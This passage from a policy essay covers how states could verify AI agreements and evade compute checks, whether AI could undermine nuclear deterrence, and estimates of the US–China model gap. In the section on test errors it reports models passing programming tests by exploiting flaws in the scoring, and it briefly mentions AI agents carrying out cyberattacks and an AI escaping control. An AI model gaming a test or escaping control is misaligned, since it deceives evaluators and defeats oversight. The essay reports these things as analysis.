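Most proposals for verification begin with chips, because inspectors can count them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, describe a system in which companies confidentially declare the large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. A verifier must then establish that

- the declared work is what the companies say it is,
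- this work obeys the rules,
- nobody is using the declared chips for anything else on a large scale, and
- nobody has a large undeclared group of chips.

A cheat would go for whichever of these checks was weakest, so three strong ones would not make up for a poor fourth.

If an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, a hidden run that used that many in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would need 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 40 per cent of its advertised peak, and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The run would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips and 45 megawatts. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, the B200, is more than twice as fast.

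| Chip | Useful operations a second | Power per chip | Chips needed | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 kW | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| B200 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 2 kW | 14,000 | 29 MW |
| B200, using less precise arithmetic | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2 kW | 7,100 | 14 MW |

These are round figures, and a real run could be more or less efficient. A cheat who took a year instead of 90 days would need only about 3,500 chips and 7 megawatts for the run in the middle row. Split across ten sites, that is 350 chips and 0.7 megawatts at each, which could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. Training across many sites is harder, but *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will learn to do it with little loss of efficiency.

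To stop chips from disappearing into such sites, a verifier could track them from the factory to the scrapyard and ask to see a random sample. If a country declared a million chips and moved 14,000 of them to a secret site, inspectors who asked to see 300 would have a more than 98 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing. But sampling works only for registered chips. It would miss chips from an undeclared factory, and inspectors would struggle to trace chips that companies had sold before the agreement began.

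### Looking inside the data centre

Once a verifier knows where the chips are, it has to find out how they are being used. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors who visit declared data centres, check that the total computing power is below the agreed limit, and read the records of large training runs. Inspectors could also live on site. As a way to detect tampering, the paper cites the seals that the IAEA puts on nuclear material.

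Operators could start a banned training run as soon as inspectors left, and inspectors would struggle to find an undeclared site. Satellite and infrared images could help inspectors decide where to look, but Baker and colleagues treat such images only as a supplement, because a state could build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility.

Sensors on the power supply would reveal more about what declared chips are doing. Each job should take a predictable amount of time and electricity. If a job runs unusually slowly, or the chips draw more power than it needs, some of them may be doing secret work. This method is limited by its precision, since a 5 per cent error across a million declared chips could hide the work of 50,000 chips, more than three times what the 90-day run on B200s needs.

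A verifier could also use the training logs. Developers can save copies of a model as it trains and record the data and code they used between one copy and the next. The verifier picks a few of these stretches at random, repeats them on chips it trusts, and checks that it ends up with roughly the same model. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. A dishonest developer might still invent a convincing log for a run that never took place and use the chips for something else, and Baker and colleagues say researchers have not yet solved all the problems in detecting this. Recomputation would also miss a run on undeclared chips.

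Devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips could expose false logs. The best versions would need changes to some of the most advanced equipment in a data centre, and they could not read encrypted traffic without the key.

In principle, the best way to check compliance would be through the chips themselves. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of every large job the chip performed. More ambitious designs would block banned jobs. But hackers have repeatedly broken the security features of chips from leading companies, sometimes on tiny budgets. American and Chinese officials would also each worry about relying on chips designed or made in the other country. Chips already in use might need replacing, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

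Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they list were getting little or no attention in early 2025. Grants for one leading family of designs came to $4.1 million in 2024, a tiny fraction of the cost of the data centres they would monitor. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are still hopeful because they think greater access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

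### Relying on people to talk

Staff could report cheating long before the hardware was ready. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymity, financial rewards, and regular private meetings between employees and verifiers, so that a would-be whistleblower does not have to risk arranging one. Verifiers could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Many people would know something, judging by the 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and the 1,254 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini.

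A state could get around this with a small, carefully vetted team. The team could be even smaller as AI does more of the work of building AI, though somebody would probably still have to build and maintain the data centre.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning against relying on numbers alone. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian work. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials doubted this explanation but could not disprove it.

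Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States that year, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but the treaty included no checks that could have shown them this.

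The treaty had no inspections, and Soviet scientists had no safe way to contact a foreign verifier, so the case doesn't show that a well-designed whistleblower programme would fail. But it shows that a determined state can keep a very large secret for well over a decade, using ordinary civilian research as cover. AI offers at least as much cover, since companies use the same chips and many of the same methods for harmless products.

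### What inspection gives away

States often have a good reason to keep inspectors out even when they are complying with an agreement, because inspections that prove compliance can also make them less secure. Coe and Vaynman find this tradeoff in the Cold War superpower rivalry and in Iraq after the Gulf War, among other cases.

For example, an agreement might be worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. Thorough inspections would catch nearly all cheating, but they would carry a 30 per cent chance of exposing secrets worth 50, an expected loss of 15, so the state would refuse them. Lighter inspections would carry an expected loss of only 5, but they would miss most cheating, so the rival would refuse those. No level of inspection would satisfy both states, although both would gain from a limit that each could trust. If a new method cut the chance of exposure from thorough inspections to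 10 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 5 and the two could agree.

AI secrets are unusually easy to steal, since an inspector might copy a model's weights or note down a training method. The locations of data centres are less useful to a competitor but very useful to a saboteur, and under MAIM even a tour of the cooling system would help a state plan an attack. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But those countries could still retaliate after losing a base, while a state that lost its main data centres might lose the AI race.

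Engineers may be able to ease the dilemma more for AI than for tanks or missiles, because a computer can check secret material without revealing it to anyone. The verifier could supply a small group of chips and guard them against tampering, inside a room controlled by the inspected state. An agreed program would run on the chips, test the developer's model and logs, and return a short answer, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". The inspected state would search everyone and everything leaving the room. Harack and colleagues propose combining a data centre of this kind, which both sides would check, with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that such tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

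This would protect weights and training methods better than a country's overall position, because a verifier would still learn roughly how many chips its rival had and where. Armed forces and spy agencies may also refuse to let any outside device near their systems, however well it keeps secrets. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify even after five years of serious work.

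### How quickly the checks must work

Checks help only if they detect cheating early enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that agree to develop at a fraction g of full speed. If one cheats by going at full speed and the other finds out L months later, the cheat is by then ahead by (1 − g)L months of full-speed work. If the agreed pace is half speed, detection after six months leaves the cheat with a three-month head start, and detection after one month leaves it with two weeks. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay because they would see new models before release. The firms could then keep to a slower pace in a wider range of circumstances.

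Governments would need something similar across borders, and would also have to act on what they learned. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier that finds something odd should first ask for an explanation, and could then investigate, demand more intrusive checks or ask the state to halt the suspicious chips for a time. Each step gives a cheating state more time. That would be tolerable if a three-month head start mattered little, but if it could bring a decisive strategic advantage, the verifier might need to stop the chips before asking for an explanation.

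The checks also become less effective as technology improves. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given capability each year, a capability that once took 8 × 10²⁶ operations would take only 10²⁶ after three years. The agreement would have to lower its limit to an eighth to hold capability at the same level, and a banned run would then need only about 1,800 B200s for 90 days. A state that had stolen model weights could skip training and would need only enough chips to run the copy. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and accept that most of their methods would miss anything much smaller.

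*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that growth in computing power limits how long states can verify restraint. If a verifier can account for all but 2 per cent of a country's chips, the computing power left unaccounted for doubles each time the total does. Baker and colleagues also doubt that any limit on computing power could hold for ever. They think verification should give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

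It is uncertain how much time governments have to prepare the checks. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a shared purpose, but could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute. They expect the latter to become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Their estimate is more convincing because it assumes rapid algorithmic progress and training spread over many sites. But if Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could be 6 to 12 months away, most of the verification hardware would arrive too late, and an early agreement would have to rely on chip records, inspectors and whistleblowers.

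### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, rather than AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

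A year later Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set rules for AI and make it a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. The proposal is as much about who writes the rules and who shares in the benefits as it is about safety. Xi's reported remarks did not commit China to limiting its most advanced systems.

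Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September produced agreements that included better communication on AI risks. After the Washington meeting, Axios reported that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't show that the dialogue will focus on superintelligence.

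At his third meeting with Trump, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control, according to the official Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese summary, both sides also promised more cooperation on AI and a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and Washington had not yet published its own account. In Shenzhen the same day, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

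Neither government could check much of this. A test message would show whether somebody answers the incident channel, but not whether the other side reports every incident. There is no agreed test for whether an AI system is under human control. Checking the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons would require seeing software and procedures that no nuclear power is likely to show a rival. The channel could still help if an American AI system attacked a Chinese network by accident and Washington needed to say so quickly. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so Beijing would need some other reason to believe it.

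The dispute over chips may also make verification harder. On 16 November the United States issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, which they could still do in September. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes analysts who expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with similar measures, and one who thinks Trump can deliver less of what he promises now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress. A chip register would require China to declare every large group of advanced chips it has, including any smuggled ones. China has a reason to leave chips off the register as long as the United States might use it to close China's remaining routes to them.

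## The view that no state will gain a decisive advantage

A fifth group of writers thinks the first state to build very powerful AI is unlikely to dominate the rest, a possibility the other four groups take seriously. Some of them argue that nuclear weapons would protect a state that fell behind. Others argue that new capabilities turn into power too slowly for any single moment to be decisive. If they are right, a nuclear power that learned it was a year behind would have reason to worry about its economy and armed forces, but not about its survival.

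### What nuclear weapons prevent

James Fearon makes the fullest case for this view in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his 2025 essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear missiles removed that step, so a weak state that has them can do terrible harm to a strong one. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon concludes that even an enormous AI-driven boom would not enable a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

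He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival can outbid a stronger opponent that has less at stake.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. The attack costs I and succeeds with probability π, and if it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

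(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, an attacker with a 50 per cent chance of success needs a prize worth 1,020. The prize needed falls to about 122 at 90 per cent and about 20 at 99 per cent. The paper leaves retaliation out of its model of the AGI race because it assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely, but Fearon thinks the loser would still have its missiles.

States without nuclear weapons would have this protection only through an ally. Fearon also accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

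### Finding every hidden weapon

To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy or disable a rival's whole nuclear force at once, or stop nearly all the weapons that survived. Submarines are probably the hardest part of that force to find. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

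AI might help an attacker find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But the defender could jam the sensors, play recorded submarine sounds underwater, or keep its real submarines close to home. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would need to destroy all of them. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and those chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. A new sensor that worked equally well against all of them could raise this to nearly 95 per cent, but the attacker would still have about a one in twenty chance of losing its own cities.

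Road-mobile missile launchers look more vulnerable, because AI is already good at tasks like finding them in satellite images. An attacker that can narrow down a launcher's position needs fewer warheads to destroy it. But the defender's best countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones faster, none of which requires AI as good as its rival's.

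An attacker might instead use AI to break into the networks that carry launch orders. Fearon expects the effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Britain also gives its submarine commanders sealed letters that may tell them to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically.

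Nobody can rehearse such an attack. Testing malware on a rival's nuclear network could look like the start of a war, and no test could cover thousands of sensors, missiles and people working together for the first time. Fearon points out that an AI system might produce a forecast of success, but leaders would have no good way to tell whether it was right.

The Cold War partly supports both sides of this argument. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. A technological lead can therefore weaken a rival's nuclear forces for years. But according to Winter-Levy, the United States never became good enough to attempt a disarming strike.

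### Stopping every missile

A missile shield would have to track hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on both, and rivals could falsify their missile tests to mislead it. Fearon notes that even a perfect shield would leave a country vulnerable to bombs smuggled in or sent by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

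*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) presents the best challenge to this reasoning. Pimpale thinks retaliation has been secure because preventing it costs too much, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender cannot afford to keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

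A state with such cheap engineering could put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit. It could also search the oceans with radar and laser satellites, which might detect submarines as deep as 200 metres, and send underwater drones to follow them. The state that was behind could build more silos, but each silo might cost more to build than it would cost the rival to defeat.

Pimpale predicts that AI could cut military costs by a factor of ten, but in his example that would bring the interceptor down only to $1 million, the same price as the missile. To reach $100,000, its cost would have to fall a hundredfold. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies to show how much AI might save. Research and administration make up between about half and two thirds of their spending, so if AI did all of this work for free, their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

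Pimpale expects further savings because manufacturing includes a lot of office work and many components are expensive mainly to design and test. Even so, AI would have to remove at least two thirds of the remaining costs to achieve a tenfold reduction. The defender could also choose cheaper countermeasures than silos. Pimpale shows that a large AI lead could make nuclear deterrence harder to maintain, but his figures do not show that the leading state could prevent retaliation.

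All of this concerns weapons that people can already describe. Fearon resists considering others, arguing that if AI could do anything at all, no defence would make sense. Racing wouldn't make sense either, on this argument, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Before modern medicine, for example, people would have struggled to imagine a virus.

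### How quickly a capability becomes power

Even a very capable AI system has to work through factories, armies and governments. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did. Fearon argues that if AI designed a superb drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, train the units and settle thousands of disputes about money and responsibility. Rendall and colleagues cite the military AI writer Paul Scharre for the same objection to forecasts of explosive change. Karl Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks major economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely.

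Slow adoption would also delay defences. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and is due to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to existing warheads usually take a decade. Suppose a rival needed five years to build a system for tracking submarines, the United States noticed after two, and its response took ten. American submarines would then be exposed for seven years. Slow adoption makes the world safer only if states can deploy countermeasures sooner than their rivals can build the threats, which might be possible with decoys and netting but would not be with new submarines.

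The argument is also weaker for software, which a state can copy and use without building a factory. Fearon expects strict separation from outside networks to protect nuclear forces, but he is less sure it would protect conventional ones. A state that could suddenly disable a rival's military networks and protect its own might gain a large advantage, at least for a while. Lalwani says very fast AI progress could change her conclusions about deterrence.

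### Mazarr's proposal

In his 2026 essay, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and he bases a policy on this. AI might be far better than people at programming years before it transformed biology or military strategy, and discoveries would still need testing and production. If so, no single advance would let one country dominate another, so no country would need to attack to prevent being dominated.

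Under his proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others, improve its intelligence on foreign AI (including accidents and misuse), and invest enough not to fall far behind.

The most important part of Mazarr's proposal is resilience. He wants the United States to disperse and protect its AI facilities, improve cybersecurity, and prepare people and essential services to cope with disruption. He thinks the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other because neither could disarm the other by striking first, so he wants AI powers to be able to absorb an attack and retaliate. MAIM, the proposed system of deterrence by sabotage, instead requires their AI projects to remain vulnerable.

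Mazarr admits that promises would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other so little. But much of his programme would be useful even if he is wrong about the pace of AI. A well-protected power grid helps against a hostile state, a terrorist or an AI system that has escaped control. He warned that serious incidents of misuse or loss of control might begin within months, and the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents that summer fit his warning. Protecting data centres is riskier, since a rival that feared sudden progress might attack before the work was finished.

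### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Americans often justify racing by saying that China is racing too. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may believe the story, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies with earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats to win support for policies that benefited them. A motive to exaggerate does not make the claim false, so China's own behaviour is better evidence of whether it is racing.

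China's official plans mostly concern putting AI to use, though the 2017 national plan also aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese officials' views agree that the officials see the competition as gradual, with wide use mattering as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and make better use of it.

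Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes a February 2026 analysis of China's military AI by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The analysis covers warship management, language models that assess threats, and unmanned systems for surveillance and attack. China is also building more nuclear warheads.

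The evidence suggests that China is competing hard to use AI, including in war, but not that its government is racing to build superintelligence. That difference may do little to reassure American planners, because an AI system that helps a Chinese warship recognise threats would worry them whether or not Chinese leaders believed in superintelligence.

### When a false belief is enough

The main reply to this view is that states act on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, fear that it could might make states quick to fire in a crisis. In the first-strike example, an attacker who is surer of success needs a much smaller gain to justify striking. A leader who wrongly believed an overconfident report about a new submarine detector would make the same calculation as one who had good reason to believe it.

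Fearon doubts that many leaders would start a nuclear war on such evidence. Lalwani similarly asks whether a president would trust an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. These doubts are reasonable, but they apply mainly to the attacker, who has to be almost certain of success. Uncertainty about AI can discourage a planned attack and still alarm the defender, who may react to a mere suspicion that its weapons are no longer safe.

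Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect frightened nuclear powers to move towards hair-trigger alert and to take more ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Pimpale thinks they might expand their arsenals and plan to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead had landed. They could take these steps years before anyone built a system that could disarm them. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler imagines that a state that believes it is losing explodes a nuclear weapon high above the sea off its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could wreck data centres far inland without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that its rival would respond only in kind.

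To rebut this reply, people who hold the fifth view would have to show that leaders in both Washington and Beijing trust their own weapons to survive, and would still trust them after an alarming intelligence report. They would also have to show that states can repair a newly discovered weakness before a crisis, and that leaders believe losing the race would not threaten them in other ways, such as by helping a rival turn their own people against them.

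Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but he expects the gradual pace of progress to be obvious enough to calm leaders. Early in 2026 he saw no sign that either government expected a decisive moment. Trump's talk in September of winning AI is evidence against Mazarr's view, but Trump may not mean it literally, since he is willing to sell China advanced chips.

AI progress in 2026 has weakened the claim that states will have plenty of time more than the claim that they could still retaliate. If Amodei is right about how much AI progress has sped up since the summer, a state might have only months to respond to a threat that Mueller expected to develop over years. Fearon also made an exception for AI that could control people's minds, though he considered that fanciful. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI was more persuasive than expert humans,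 but controlling the crew of a missile submarine would take much more than winning an argument.

Other evidence from 2026 supports the fifth view. The seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the one Pimpale's scenario requires. No public evidence shows that AI can track a whole fleet of missile submarines. Nuclear powers also have some defences that need no new submarines or warheads, such as decoys, printed code tables and stricter separation of their networks. But if a government sent its missile launchers into hiding during a crisis, its rival could mistake the precaution for preparation to attack.

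## Can states tell how close their rivals are?

Governments can learn a good deal about a rival's AI without its consent. They can photograph data centres from space, read company accounts, recruit spies and question engineers who change jobs. They can also test many of the rival's models. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so foreign laboratories can run them, and American companies sell access to most of theirs. Such tests put China several months behind the United States, but they cover only released models.

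### How far behind Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of 7 months. Every leading model on the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

A newer analysis by Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This roughly compares China with the United States, because in early 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged about four months.

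That standard is lenient. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If they had required a strictly higher score, the average lag would have been six months. A third method puts the lag at nearly seven months, because the average gap was 8 points and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

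The same Chinese models can be four, six or seven months behind American ones, depending on how the lag is defined. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models arrive in steps, so a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability. An analyst then has to choose whether to compare it with the better one, the worse one or a smooth line drawn through them all.

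Government testers have paid particular attention to hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports tests of two Chinese models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had both models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model that was almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

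The equivalent American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Most estimates from the autumn are at the longer end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October, and about seven months on a test of whether models can follow IKEA furniture assembly. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

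| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, overall | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, overall | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | July 2026 | About 6 months |
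| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Ahmed | Chinese models with their competitors | November 2026 | Could reach 9 months |

Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May. By October the figure was about 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A small percentage can still represent many months. The 8-point gap on Epoch AI's index was only 5 per cent of the best score in May. A Chinese official who read about the record-low 3 per cent and an American who read seven weeks later that the gap might be nine months could disagree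 in good faith about whether China was catching up.

### Errors in the tests

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests. When CAISI ran a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, scored 90 per cent. On a private programming test that CAISI had written, they scored 42 and 80 per cent. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, had ranked the model above Anthropic's Opus 4.7 for coding, but on CAISI's private test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

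*How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also describes how testing can overstate the gap. Researchers who want to keep a test private may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured copy will score worse than the original. Testers can also fail to bring out a model's full abilities. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the Chinese models because it made no special effort to adapt its methods to them.

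Some tests have become too easy to distinguish the leading models. On a school mathematics test in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98 per cent and Mythos Preview 95, a difference within the margin of error. On a much harder test of writing software exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57 and GLM-5.2 21. For El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, journalists asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online coffee shop. The models differed greatly in price, but most of the sites worked perfectly, so the exercise showed little about which country had the better AI.

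Rankings also change with the task. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day, the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking for building web pages, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the best models at hacking. The web-page ranking made the news, but a government worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the hacking assessment.

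Cheating also makes scores harder to compare, since a model may pass a programming test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the task. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and passes 15 more by cheating. It scores 75 if the tester counts cheating as success and 60 if not. A rival model that solves 65 tasks without cheating would be behind under the first rule and ahead under the second. Both rules are reasonable, because finding such flaws takes real skill, though not the skill the tester meant to measure.

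These tests also leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI warns that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. The gap could also be smaller than measured if China has a secret military model.

### An error of a few months

Suppose AI capability, measured by the length of the tasks a system can complete, doubles every four months. A rival four months behind a state then has half that state's capability. If the state's estimate of the lag could be wrong by five months in either direction, the rival might be nine months behind, with about a fifth of the state's capability, or one month ahead, with 19 per cent more. If every lag in that range is equally likely, there is a one in ten chance that the rival is ahead.

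An error of that size is plausible. Published figures for 2026 range from four months to possibly nine, even though they mostly describe models that anyone can test. Governments also know more about their own secret projects than about their rivals'. Suppose the best released American model is four months ahead of the best Chinese one, and each country has an unreleased model six months better than its released one. American officials who compare their secret model with China's public one will think they are ten months ahead, while Chinese officials who make the same comparison will think they are two months ahead.

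Careful analysts would allow for hidden models, but they would have to guess how good those models were. ChinaTalk, for example, adds two months to the American lead to account for them. Such a guess could quickly become outdated if either government told its developers to keep new models secret.

A lag in months also does not show how dangerous the weaker model is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, despite being six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A state defending its networks needs to know what its rival can do, as well as which state is ahead.

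### Who is ahead in what

Even perfect tests of models would not show how states rank overall, because different states lead in different inputs and uses of AI. This also gives smaller countries more influence than would be expected from their own models.

| Input or use | United States and China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The United States is far ahead in computing power | Taiwan makes most of the best chips, using Dutch machines, and South Korea makes much of the memory |
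| Electricity | China generates about twice as much | Gulf states have cheap energy and money for data centres |
| Best models | The United States is months ahead | France has a serious developer, Mistral, but it trails both |
| Open release | China is ahead | France also releases open-weight models |
| Deployment | American companies earn far more, while Chinese models are often cheaper | Most countries use models from abroad |
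| Military use | Public evidence does not show a clear leader | Ukraine and Russia have years of experience with drones in war |

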